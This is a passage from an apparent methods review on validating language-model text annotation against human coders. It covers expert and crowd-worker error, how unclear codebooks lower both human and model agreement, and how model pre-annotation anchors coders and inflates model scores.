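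Bermejo and colleagues scored the students and four models against the experts' final labels. All four models did better than the students on every question. On the three questions where everyone had the same instructions, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the experts' labels on at least 70% of articles, a common benchmark for acceptable agreement between coders. The students did not reach that benchmark. These two models generally did better on articles the authors had found difficult than the students did on the easy ones. The best half of the students sometimes matched or beat GPT-3.5-turbo but stayed behind the newer models. All four models are now several generations old.

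The models at first received only short questions, such as whether the article criticised municipal management. Adding explanations and examples of criticism to the instructions for two of the models did not systematically improve the results. This suggests that the experts relied on careful reading and knowledge of Spanish politics, which a model can also have, rather than on private rules like those that may have shaped the dialogue labels. The experts' labels are therefore a fairer test of a model than the dialogue labels.

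The comparison with the students is less informative because it can't show which kind of expertise they lacked. They did best on their second article, which suggests that practice helped before they grew tired. Bermejo and colleagues also report that two runs of the same model gave the same answer to the first question 97% to 100% of the time, against 58% for two students. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the student figure measures agreement between different people.

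*Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of how news stories frame an issue, found that generative models did worse than manual coders on every task. The models' work was satisfactory on simple tasks such as judging relevance, but not on the more interpretive ones.

### When the truth is on record

People made the reference in all of these comparisons, so nobody could measure how often the experts were wrong. Törnberg (2024) could measure expert error in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, the journal version of the GPT-4 study of Twitter messages, because the right answer was the politician's recorded party.

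Three researchers with PhDs in political science or related fields labelled 500 messages. Crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk also labelled them, with ten workers for each message. Amazon had marked these workers as especially reliable, and Törnberg rejected all answers from anyone who failed a control question. GPT-4 received the same instructions as the experts.

| | Average coder | Most common answer | Most common answer if errors were unrelated |
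|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 83.0% | 86.0% | 92% |
| Ten crowd workers | 80.4% | 85.4% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | | |

The experts' knowledge of politics gave each of them an advantage of less than 3 percentage points. Once each group had voted, the gap between the groups was three messages out of 500. A researcher who needed labels for this task could have used the crowd workers with almost no loss.

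The last column shows how accurate a majority vote should be, given the average coder's accuracy. If ten people are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote should almost always be right, yet the crowd's vote was wrong on 14.6% of messages. Both groups must have found the same messages hard. Some, such as birthday wishes to staff, were close to unguessable, and a vote on those is no better than chance.

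Other messages misled people. One Republican politician wrote that Down Syndrome Awareness Month helps show how people with the condition "play a vital role in our lives and communities." Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that the author was a Democrat, probably because they associate Democrats with the rights of minorities. GPT-4 correctly identified the author as a Republican and, when asked for a reason, connected the message to opposition to abortion. Törnberg notes that the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

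If the parties had been unknown and a researcher had used the experts' most common answer as the reference, the formula for measured accuracy gives GPT-4 a score of about 81%, assuming its errors were unrelated to theirs. Its score would probably have been somewhat higher, because it never missed a message on which the human coders had agreed on the right answer, so its mistakes fell on messages that people also found hard. Either way, the researcher would have concluded that GPT-4 was less accurate than the experts, although it was 7 points more accurate than their combined vote.

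The task is unusual, which limits how far these figures apply to other projects. There was no codebook, so coders could not benefit from practicing with one or helping to write it. The label was also the author's party, which a message such as a birthday greeting may not reveal, so an expert could choose the wrong party without misreading the text. If the task were to label what a text says, experts would probably be wrong on fewer than 17% of texts. GPT-4 might also have seen some of the messages in training, although Törnberg reports similar performance on users whose affiliation was not public.

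### How crowd workers go wrong

Many of these comparisons follow the design of Gilardi and colleagues. In spring 2023 they had crowd workers and the model then behind ChatGPT label 6,183 tweets and news articles, and scored both against labels from trained students. The model was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average. Two crowd workers gave the same label 56% of the time, and two trained students did so 79% of the time.

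The scores counted only texts on which both students agreed. At 79% agreement, that leaves out about a fifth of the texts, probably the hardest ones. The categories also came from the researchers' own earlier project, and the students had learned them in training, while the crowd workers had only the written instructions. The model is long obsolete, but the paper is still useful as evidence that crowd workers often disagree when they receive a complicated codebook without training.

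The more recent *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* had crowd workers label texts from 14 political science studies. Here too, the crowd workers agreed less with the other human coders than the models did, on both high-agreement and low-agreement tasks. Each worker labelled 20 texts, 10 chosen because the models agreed on them most and 10 because they agreed least. The agreement rates therefore describe a mixture of very easy and very hard texts, not the original collections.

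Low agreement between crowd workers and experts matters more when the crowd workers' errors are systematic, because a larger panel removes only random errors. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes such a case. Experts, crowd workers and models rated how empathetic the replies in conversations were, on 21 components. The kappa between crowd workers and experts ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33, and the crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. The paper suggests that the crowd workers judged what the writer seemed to intend, while the experts judged what the writer expressed.

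Adding more crowd workers would make their average rating more consistent but no less generous. A model trained to match the crowd's ratings, or chosen because it agrees with them, would be generous too. For a study of how ordinary people experience a conversation, though, the crowd's ratings may be the right reference and the experts' ratings the biased ones. The researcher has to decide whose judgment the study is meant to measure before choosing the coders.

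### What experts cost and what they share

Experts are expensive, and much of the cost comes before they label anything the researcher will use. To prepare for a reference set of 195 remarks, each of the assistants who wrote the codebook for customer-service dialogues labelled 545 remarks, counting repeats, and attended a meeting after each round.

Cheaper coders can cost more than they seem to. At the error rates estimated from the Spanish articles, it would take the majority vote of 17 students to match one expert, even if the students' errors were independent. At about 6 minutes per student, each article would take more than an hour and a half of reading.

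Because experts are scarce, projects often have only two or three, and researchers rarely recruit more to check them. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) uses datasets from specialised fields where crowd workers might not label the data well. It scores models against the original experts' labels and recruits no new annotators, on the grounds that a comparison with those highly selected experts could be unfair. That is reasonable for comparing models, but without a second set of expert labels, nobody can tell how many of the models' apparent errors are really mistakes in the original labels.

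Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that common training can lead experts to make the same mistakes. If three former students of the same professor agree closely, they may all be right, or they may all have learned the same disputed definition. Subject specialists also disagree on hard texts.

Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025), in *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, found a sign that expert coders share a taste in phrasing. They asked three experienced qualitative researchers to summarise each of 15 sentences, mostly from interviews, in a word or short phrase. The researchers then rated one another's phrases, phrases produced by models, and a standard that other coders had agreed on through discussion. The experts' phrases sometimes differed from the standard, yet their colleagues often rated them highly. Some models came closer to the standard but received lower ratings. The raters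 may have recognised good summaries that the standard had missed, or they may have preferred phrases written the way they would write them. With 15 sentences and three raters, the study is too small to distinguish these explanations.

The best protection against biases that expert coders share is to choose experts with different backgrounds, for example from two research groups that disagree about the concept, and to report agreement within and between the groups. If agreement is high within each group but low between them, the codebook doesn't settle the disputed definition, and a model's score will depend on which group made the reference.

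An expert reference can also be stricter than a project needs. For *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), two coders experienced in assessing humanitarian needs labelled interview transcripts, with a detailed codebook and plenty of time. The best models agreed with them on 87% to 93% of labels. The paper notes that many aid organisations code such data in a hurry and less consistently, so a comparison with ideal coding may understate how useful a model would be to them. To find out whether a model would improve on current practice, a researcher should score the organisation's ordinary coders against the same expert labels.

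## How an unclear codebook lowers human and model agreement together

If a codebook does not say whether a post about a stadium funding dispute is political, each coder has to classify it without guidance, and so does the model. Some will count the post and others won't, so the coders agree less with one another and the model agrees less with the coders, although nobody has misread anything. Better coders and more votes help little, because the gap is in the instructions. A researcher who looks only at the model's low score may blame the model and pay for a stronger one.

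### Seven categories in Russian news posts

*The Limits of De-Politicizing–and Also of Annotation* (Gong, Hopkins and Wolken, 2026) studied how Russian-language news outlets covered politics before and after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The researchers collected posts by 20 outlets on VK, Russia's largest social network, and had five undergraduates label a sample of 1,950. Two students read the posts in Russian and three read English translations by GPT-4. The researchers then had GPT-o3-mini label the posts and scored its labels against the students' majority labels.

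They also measured how well four sets of GPT labels agreed with one another. GPT-4o and GPT-o3-mini each produced one set from the Russian text and one from the English. The last two columns of the table come from a second sample, of Facebook posts. The "share" columns give the percentage of posts to which the students' majority label applied.

| Category | Students' alpha (VK) | GPT alpha (VK) | Share (VK) | F1 (VK) | Share (Facebook) | F1 (Facebook) |
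|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Putin | 0.887 | 0.940 | 7.2% | 0.92 | 6.9% | 0.76 |
| Political | 0.519 | 0.826 | 47.9% | 0.84 | 58.2% | 0.74 |
| Negative about Putin | 0.365 | 0.621 | 0.8% | 0.73 | 2.0% | 0.43 |
| Mentions the Russian government | 0.338 | 0.718 | 24.5% | 0.68 | 46.7% | 0.54 |
| Negative about the government | 0.217 | 0.450 | 2.7% | 0.29 | 20.5% | 0.28 |
| Good news for the government | 0.208 | 0.537 | 5.1% | 0.39 | 5.9% | 0.22 |
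| Bad news for the government | 0.148 | 0.446 | 2.7% | 0.23 | 18.1% | 0.27 |

On VK, the categories rank in almost the same order by the students' alpha as by the model's F1. A coder only has to find a name to decide whether a post mentions Putin, but has to judge how the news reflects on the Russian government to decide whether it is unambiguously bad news for that government. The students agreed on the second question only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

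### Hard concepts, noisy labels or rare labels

A difficult or badly defined concept would lower human and model agreement together, because both people and models would struggle with it. Careless student coders would have the same effect, because poor reference labels lower the score of even a perfect model. A rare concept would also lower both alpha and F1.

Rarity alone does not seem to explain the low agreement. "Mentions Putin" and "good news" are about equally rare on VK, but the students' alpha is 0.887 for "mentions Putin" and 0.208 for "good news", and the model's F1 is 0.92 and 0.39 respectively. On Facebook, bad news was no longer rare, since the students applied the label to 18.1% of posts, but the model's F1 was still only 0.27. Rarity does make some figures less reliable, such as the F1 of 0.73 for posts negative about Putin, which is based on 12 posts.

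Noise in the reference labels explains more, but probably not everything. For "political", an alpha of 0.519 means that, if the students' errors were unrelated, each student was wrong on about 14% of posts and a majority of three was wrong on about 5%. A perfect model would then have matched about 95% of the labels. GPT-o3-mini matched 84%, which corresponds to a true accuracy of about 88%. The "bad news" labels are much noisier. When one student marked a post as bad news, another student who read it probably agreed about one time in five. A perfect model would have had a kappa of at most 0.38 with one such student (the square root of the alpha, 0.148), and somewhat more with a majority. Kappa and F1 are nearly equal for a label this rare, so the model's F1 of 0.23 is low even compared with that limit.

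Agreement among the GPT labels, which doesn't depend on the students, falls from an alpha of 0.940 to 0.446 across the seven categories. The three categories with the lowest GPT alpha are also the three on which the students did worst. Student carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't lower agreement among the GPT labels. Something about those categories makes them hard for both human and model coders to apply consistently.

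GPT alpha is also higher than the students' alpha in every row, but that doesn't show the codebook was clearer than the students' agreement suggests. Two models from one company have much of their training in common and may fill a gap in the codebook in the same way.

The students' results show that the codebook was not the only problem, however. On whether a post mentions the Russian government, alpha was 0.424 among the students who read Russian and 0.160 among those who read the translations, with the same codebook and the same posts. Reading the original hardly helped on "bad news" (0.169 against 0.117).

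Some disagreement also carries over from one category to another. Coders judge whether a post is good or bad news for the government only if it explicitly mentions a Russian government actor, so two students who disagree about who counts as a government actor will also disagree about the news. When only posts that mention the government are counted, the students' alpha for "bad news" rises from 0.148 to 0.309, and GPT alpha from 0.446 to 0.559. Part of that gain comes from the label being less rare in this smaller group. Even so, a clearer definition of a government actor would probably improve agreement on the three categories that depend on it.

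Gong and colleagues had already revised the codebook several times. Their first definition of "political" covered anything with any relevance to politics or government. The final one requires an explicit reference to politics, government institutions, policy, military action or diplomacy, and excludes posts that merely mention a leader. The published figures all come from the final version, so they can't show whether a low alpha is due to the concept itself or to how it was defined. Testing that would require coding the same texts under different instructions.

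### Fourteen political science studies

Nakamura and colleagues covered a wider range of concepts. They took one concept from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, and drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. For each concept they prepared a codebook in a standard format, with a definition, rules for "yes" and "no", and a note on borderline cases. They used GPT-5.5 to draft the contents from the description in the published article, then checked the draft against the article. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, labelled the texts without training or discussion. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the same texts.

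Human alpha ranged from 0.87 for attacks on an opponent to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament. Two coders agreed on emotive rhetoric in 53% of speeches, about the rate expected by chance. The codebook for that concept lists strong language without a clear emotional appeal as a borderline case but gives no rule for labelling it.

| | Seven studies with higher human alpha | Seven studies with lower human alpha |
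|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between people and each model, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Split among models when the people are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Split among models when the people disagree | 0.250 | 0.239 |

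Agreement between models and people was high where people agreed with one another and low where they didn't. In the seven harder studies, the models agreed with people at least as much as people agreed with one another.

For the third and fourth rows, the researchers set aside one person's labels, grouped the texts by whether the other two people agreed, and counted how often the models matched the third person. If all texts were equally hard and everyone's errors were unrelated, the models would match that person equally often in both groups. In the easier studies, the models matched the third person on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of the texts where they disagreed, so the texts that divided two people were also harder for the models or for the third person.

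The last two rows give the chance that two randomly drawn models label a text differently, where the same model can be drawn twice. The chance is 0 when all 13 models agree, 0.14 when one differs from the rest, 0.26 when two differ, and at most 0.5. On texts that people labeled differently, the models typically split about 11 to 2.

Nakamura and colleagues call the models and the people "observationally equivalent" because agreement rates alone don't distinguish them. The term describes agreement, not accuracy, since a model and a person can share a misreading. The human baseline was also fairly weak, because the coders had no training and, as the researchers acknowledge, probably agreed less than a trained team would have.

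They checked whether their short codebooks were to blame by repeating the exercise with three detailed codebooks written by other researchers. The three doctoral students had an alpha of 0.51 when coding whether manifesto sentences concern economic or social policy, and the original coders had 0.45. For nostalgia in manifestos, the figures were 0.55 and 0.56. The best models agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another. The result therefore holds up, but even with detailed instructions written by specialists, both teams fell well short of the usual threshold for reliable labels.

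Human and model agreement do not always fall together. In the TED-talk study by Imamovic and colleagues, students did not reach high agreement when they applied a complicated scheme that separates feelings, judgements of people and appreciation of things. The models came closest to the senior researcher's labels, and one reached an F1 of 0.77 after fine-tuning. None of the students was a native English speaker, so their low agreement may be due more to the coders than to the scheme.

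### Texts that divide specialists

A text on which doctoral students disagree may still have a right answer that a specialist would see. To test this, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with doctorates who worked on the topics of two of the studies, climate security at the United Nations and the conditions attached to World Bank loans. Each used the same codebook as everyone else to label the 20 texts from one study that the crowd workers had labelled. The models had agreed on half of these texts and disagreed on the other half.

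| Agreement between two members of the same group | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models split |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The researchers chose the texts by how far the models agreed, so the pattern in the models' row was built in. They did not select texts by the specialists' agreement, yet it fell from 93% on the easy texts to 60% on the hard ones, which is not far above chance for a yes-or-no question. Knowing the subject therefore could not settle most of the hard cases. Crowd workers agreed no better on the easy texts than on the hard ones, which looks more like inattention than ambiguity. With only five specialists and 20 texts in each column, the study can show only roughly how similar specialists and students are.

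These results suggest that some texts are ambiguous under the codebook as written. It would be useful to know how many of a model's mismatches fall on such texts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate this for labels on an ordered scale, such as scores for student work. A new pair of people, who had no part in making the reference labels, receives the model's instructions and labels a small sample. If these people are wrong on a share h of texts and the model on a share m, the method attributes

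m × h / (h + m)

of the model's errors to the task and the rest to the model. It does this separately for near misses, one step away on the scale, and for larger errors.

If human coders and the model are each wrong on 20% of texts, the formula attributes half of the model's errors to the task. But it gives the same result whether the coders and the model make errors on the same texts or on entirely different ones, and only the first case is evidence of ambiguity. Careless coders would also make the task look more ambiguous than it is. Comparing answers text by text, as Nakamura and colleagues did, gives better evidence. Xu and colleagues' main claim is still sound. On an ambiguous task, a researcher who keeps tuning a model until it closely matches the labels is probably fitting it to the coders' habits.

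### Rewriting one codebook

The closest thing to an experiment on codebook clarity used texts advising American presidents during Cold War crises. Coders decided whether each text was mainly about an adversary's domestic politics and will to fight, or about military matters. Three doctoral students using the standard codebook had an alpha of 0.27. One of them then wrote a longer version with clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, guidance on texts that mix the two subjects, and four example texts. When the same three students and the same 13 models labelled the same 100 texts again with the new codebook, human alpha rose to 0.64.

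Assuming the coders' errors are unrelated and about half the texts are political, each coder's error rate fell from about 24% to about 10%. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human coders. Most of the recent models improved, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the smallest models, got worse.

The human coders may have improved for other reasons. They were seeing the texts for the second time, one of them had written the new rules, and all three expected the new rules to help. Nobody relabelled the texts under the old codebook for comparison. Two findings reduce some of these concerns. After the revision, the coders disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with one another, so the new rules did not lead them to a shared interpretation that differed from the original study's. The researchers also randomly assigned crowd workers to codebooks,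 including both versions of this one, and report that the clearer version improved the crowd's coding, though each codebook had only about 11 workers.

The models' improvement is harder to interpret, because the labels they had to match changed too. Under the same assumptions, a perfect model's kappa with one person would rise from 0.52 to 0.80 because the people made fewer mistakes. A model with an alpha of 0.35 against the old labels could reach about 0.54 against the new ones with the same answers. The two small models' results are more informative, because cleaner labels should have raised their scores if their answers had stayed the same. They must have applied the longer instructions worse than the short ones.

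### Scoring old instructions against new labels

Cheng and colleagues ran a larger test with GPT-4o on their six business tasks. The model labelled each set of texts once with instructions from earlier research and once with the codebook the research assistants had developed over several rounds. Kappa was higher with the new codebook on every task, by 0.1 to 0.5. The largest gains were on the two customer-service dialogue tasks, where kappa with the old instructions had been below 0.1.

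But the assistants had made the reference labels under the new codebook, which gives that codebook an advantage. Suppose the old instructions exclude stadium disputes, the new ones include them, and such disputes make up 10% of the posts. A model that follows its instructions perfectly will match 90% of the reference labels with the old codebook and all of them with the new one. The 10-point gain comes entirely from the change of definition, and the old instructions may have been just as clear.

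Cheng and colleagues deliberately treat the refined codebook as the definition of the concept and ask whether the older instructions lead a model to it, which is useful for a team that has settled on its definition. They also expect their estimate to be conservative, because clearer rules should reduce the mistakes that the model and the reference share, but this doesn't address a change of definition. Still, a kappa below 0.1 means that the model following the old instructions agreed with the labels barely more than chance would predict. A modest change in definition would not lower agreement that much, so the old instructions were probably poor whichever definition is used.

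In a better design, people would label the same texts with both versions of the codebook, and the researcher would score the model's labels from each version against the human labels from that version. Alternatively, the researcher can rewrite a codebook without changing its definitions and score the model against existing labels.

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, reorganised each entry in three political science codebooks into a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what belongs and what does not, and any examples from the original. They then scored two small models against the original projects' labels, using the average F1 score across labels, weighted by how common each label is.

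| Codebook | Number of labels | Llama 8B, original | Llama 8B, rewritten | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Protests in the United States | 8 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The rewriting clearly helped on protests, helped one model on violence, and made no difference on the manifestos. Halterman and Keith also read a sample of Mistral's answers and found that the reference label was wrong in 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the dataset, which is far too few to explain scores this low.

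### Models that do not follow the codebook

A clear codebook can't help a model that doesn't use it. Halterman and Keith tested whether models follow the codebook by adding a rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adding a remark about elephants to the document. A model that follows instructions should reject the label only when both the rule and the elephant are present, but both models did poorly. Mistral also suggested a welfare label for a manifesto statement about education spending, although the codebook excludes education from that label, and it labelled an event a rally because the word "rally" appeared in the article. In one comparison, it did better with the label alone than with the label and its definition.

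Projects define the same word differently. The American protest dataset counts rallies in support of a person or an issue as protests, while CAMEO, a widely used scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. A model that relies on what it already associates with the word "protest" will label these rallies the same way under both codebooks, and will be wrong under at least one of them.

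He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested a codebook derived from CAMEO, in which small differences in wording change the label. An activist who announces a hunger strike against the security forces is coded as threatening, one who stages it as protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations as yielding. With only the names of the 15 labels, four small open models averaged a macro-F1 (the unweighted mean of F1 scores across labels) of 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and examples and rules for confusing cases raised it to 0.633. All four models improved at each step.

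The researchers then reversed the order of the entries in the richest codebook without changing their wording. On a subset of 312 texts, 21.2% of the models' answers changed. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would not notice the difference. But if the models make mistakes on different kinds of event under the two versions, the order of the categories could change the results of an analysis of protest trends.

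He and colleagues also swapped the label names, so that the definition of a protest, for example, appeared under another category's name. The models scored only 0.06 to 0.19 against the reassigned labels, but parts of the instructions still used the original names, so the models received contradictory directions. The order test gives clearer evidence, but it had no human comparison, and people may also be influenced by which category they read first.

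All of these models are small and old by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) gave two larger and two smaller models codebooks that economists had written for human coders. In one task, coders decided whether a chat message contained a promise. In the other two, they judged how many steps ahead a player was reasoning about what others would do. When the codebooks were used almost word for word as prompts, the models agreed with the human labels 82% to 88% of the time.

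More detail helped considerably on strategic reasoning, a technical idea that models are less likely to have learned in training. It mattered less for promises, where results depended mostly on the choice of model. The larger models used the extra detail better, while the small ones did not improve significantly and sometimes did worse, as in the Cold War example. Changes of format, framing and wording had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, the strongest model in the test. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that tricks such as assigning the model a role mattered little once the rules were clear.

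These results come only from clear texts, because Çelebi and Penczynski dropped every message on which the two human coders disagreed. Unclear rules would do the most harm on the dropped messages, so the scores probably overstate how well the codebooks work on a complete collection.

Training a model on labelled examples can make up for weak instruction-following. After Halterman and Keith trained Mistral on thousands of the coded reports from Pakistan, its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. Part of that gain may have come from learning the coders' unwritten habits, since the training and test labels came from the same project.

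### Rules that raise agreement and miss the concept

The simplest way to make coders agree is to give them a rule that leaves nothing to judgement. Suppose one team defines a political post as one about government, elections or public policy, and leaves the rest to its coders. Another team counts a post as political only if it names a politician or a government body. The first team's coders each label 85% of posts correctly according to the intended concept. The second team's coders apply their rule correctly to 99% of posts, but the rule matches the intended concept on only 80%.

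| | Judgement | Naming rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two coders agree | 74.5% | 98% |
| Score against one coder of a model that applies the codebook perfectly | 85% | 99% |
| Majority label of three coders matches the intended concept | 94% | 80% |

A researcher who compared the two projects by agreement or by model score would choose the naming rule and end up with more than three times as many wrong labels. Neither figure measures whether the labels match the intended concept, so neither would reveal these errors. Somebody who knows what the study is meant to measure has to read a sample of the posts with their final labels and check whether each post belongs in its group.

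Real codebooks involve milder versions of this tradeoff. Gong and colleagues defined "political" narrowly, partly so that coders could agree on it, and they acknowledge what the definition misses. It excludes a human-interest story about Crimea with no explicit political content, even if the story serves the Russian state by advancing its account of events. That is a real loss for a study of how a government draws attention away from politics, but a wider definition would have required the student coders to guess at an outlet's motives.

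Another common rule is to label every unclear case "no". Nakamura and colleagues warn that this can raise agreement while reducing validity. If 20% of posts are clearly political and another 10% are arguable, the rule gives a single estimate of 20%, although any figure from 20% to 30% is defensible.

Rewarding coders for agreeing can have a similar effect. In the strategic-reasoning tasks, the original researchers paid the two coders according to how often they matched and, before a second round, told them where they had differed. This makes coders read the instructions more closely, but it also gives them a reason to choose the label they expect the other to choose, whether or not they think it fits.

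### Finding the gaps before labelling everything

Researchers who hire people to label texts often learn about gaps in the codebook from the coders' questions. Halterman and Keith (2026) point out in *What is a protest anyway?* that a model can apply a vague definition without flagging it, where a person would ask what it means. A political scientist who uses a model to find protests may never have to define one, and a survey by Desai and colleagues found that many researchers don't define their concepts.

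Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement among models in place of those questions. Researchers first label a small random sample by hand and revise the rules where they differ or hesitate. They then run several models on more texts, read the ones on which the models disagree, and revise again, stopping when clearer instructions no longer reduce the disagreement. If 13 models label 1,000 posts and disagree noticeably on 80 of them, the team can read those 80 closely instead of looking for rare hard cases among all 1,000.

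The method misses any text on which every model makes the same mistake, which is why the random sample is necessary. It also raises false alarms if some of the models are too weak to follow the codebook, so the researchers advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another.

The revised codebook for climate security counts a speech if it describes climate change as a security issue, compares it with war or terrorism, or presents it as a threat to existence that requires urgent action. A speech does not count if it mentions security in one passage and climate in another. Speeches about rising seas count only if they present the harm as a direct threat and call for urgent action. A coder or a model could use this last rule to classify most speeches by leaders of island states, which readers might otherwise code differently.

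A team should test the final codebook on texts not used in the revision, with at least one coder who, like the model, has read only the finished rules. Some texts will remain arguable however many revisions are made. The team can mark these as ambiguous and report a range, using bounds that a later section explains.

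## Reference labels made with a model's help

A team can save work by having a model label the texts first and coders check its answers, a practice called pre-annotation. The result looks like an ordinary human reference because the coders can reject any label, but people who see an answer before they decide tend to stay close to it, a bias called anchoring. Any model mistakes that the coders fail to correct enter the reference, and the researcher then counts them as correct when scoring the model.

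Suppose a model and three coders each label 85% of posts correctly, with two possible labels and unrelated errors. The coders now see the model's label first. Each coder accepts it without reading the post 40% of the time and labels the other posts as before.

| | No suggestions | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Each coder right | 85% | 85% |
| Two coders agree | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Majority of three wrong | 6.1% | 9.2% |
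| Model's score against the majority | 80.7% | 90.3% |

Each coder is as accurate as before, because the copied labels are right as often as the coder's own. But on posts the model gets wrong, the majority label now repeats the model's mistake 49% of the time, up from 6%. The copied mistakes make the reference less accurate and raise J (the shared-error term in the formula for measured accuracy), so the model scores five points above its true accuracy. The coders also agree with one another more often, so the result of the usual reliability check improves too.

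The problem is older than language models. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied people who marked the grammar of sentences by editing the output of a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure. The edited annotations were worse than those people made from scratch, and they led to overestimates of parser performance.

### The experiment with 410 coders

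Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions can raise a language model's score. Their main texts were 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccine decisions. Community workers had written the codebook, which had 20 labels, and an excerpt could receive several of them or none. The coders were crowd workers from Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants. Each took part in only one condition:

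- a control group saw no suggestions
- a second group saw a list of "suggested tags" under each excerpt
- a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI
- a fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the form

GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. Five coders labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label entered the reference if at least three chose it. The researchers repeated the second condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and with conversations from Boston. In all, 410 coders made more than 7,000 annotations.

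| | Control group | Coders who saw a list of suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's average F1 over 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| F1 for trust in community organisations | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| F1 for health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| F1 for hopes for a post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4 labelled each excerpt once, so its answers were the same in both columns. The average gain of 0.32 came entirely from changes in the coders' labels. Llama's average F1 rose by about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the coders had received its own suggestions.

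Without suggestions, a majority of coders gave only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. With suggestions, that share was 81% to 87%, depending on how they were presented, and the note about AI made little difference. Highlighting the labels increased unanimity the most, with all five coders giving 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% in the control group.

The change in the last row of the table would matter to someone studying why people got vaccinated. "Basing decisions on data" went from the rarest of three personal motivations to a tie for second place. GPT-4 gave that label to only 12 excerpts, so the coders can't have copied all 19 of theirs from it. Perhaps seeing the label suggested on some excerpts made them readier to use it on others.

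The suggestions did not save time either. Coders took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's help, though the longer times include answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. Coders did feel more confident in their answers when they had help.

The annotators were crowd workers applying subjective labels on which they had shown only low to medium agreement, so the suggestions could easily sway them. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might be swayed less.

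### Correction or anchoring

Someone who trusts the model could reply that 0.47 was the misleading score. The control group's labels were noisy and many of the categories were rare, which can give even a very good model a low F1. On this view, the suggestions helped the coders notice things they had missed. Models do sometimes catch what human annotators miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts for attributes of the speaker, a model caught an Italian sentence, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", that annotators had not marked as coming from a vegetarian.

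Suggestions from a model can raise its score either by correcting coders' mistakes or by anchoring the coders, so we can't tell from a higher score which happened. An expert who has seen neither the suggestions nor the coders' labels could judge the texts on which the assisted and unassisted majorities differ. If the expert mostly sides with the assisted coders, the suggestions corrected mistakes.

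Researchers can also plant wrong suggestions on texts whose right answers they know. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves.

| Planted error | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number | 82% |
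| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the task's definitions | 31% |

People caught the errors they could see in the table but missed most of those they could find only by applying the rules. The second kind is closer to what goes wrong when a model misapplies a codebook. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. However, everybody in the experiment saw suggestions, and some people who accepted a number that broke the definitions might have chosen the same number alone, so 31% is not a measure of anchoring. Measuring anchoring would require a control group that read the tables unaided.

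A third test gives different coders suggestions from different models. If suggestions only correct mistakes, all the coders should move towards the same labels. In the vaccine experiment, they may not have. GPT-4 and Llama often disagreed, with an average F1 of 0.62 when scored against each other, yet each reached 0.79 against the coders who had seen its suggestions. At least some of those coders probably followed whichever model they saw.

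A model's suggestions can make reference labels more accurate and also bias them in that model's favor. Suppose the model in the first example is right on 95% of posts instead of 85%, with everything else unchanged. With its suggestions, the majority of three coders is wrong on 4.6% of posts, compared with 6.1% without them. But the model agrees with the resulting labels on 95.3% of posts, while a rival that is also 95% accurate, and whose errors are unrelated, agrees on only 90.9%. These labels may be the best available for studying the posts, but they are unsuitable for choosing between the two models.

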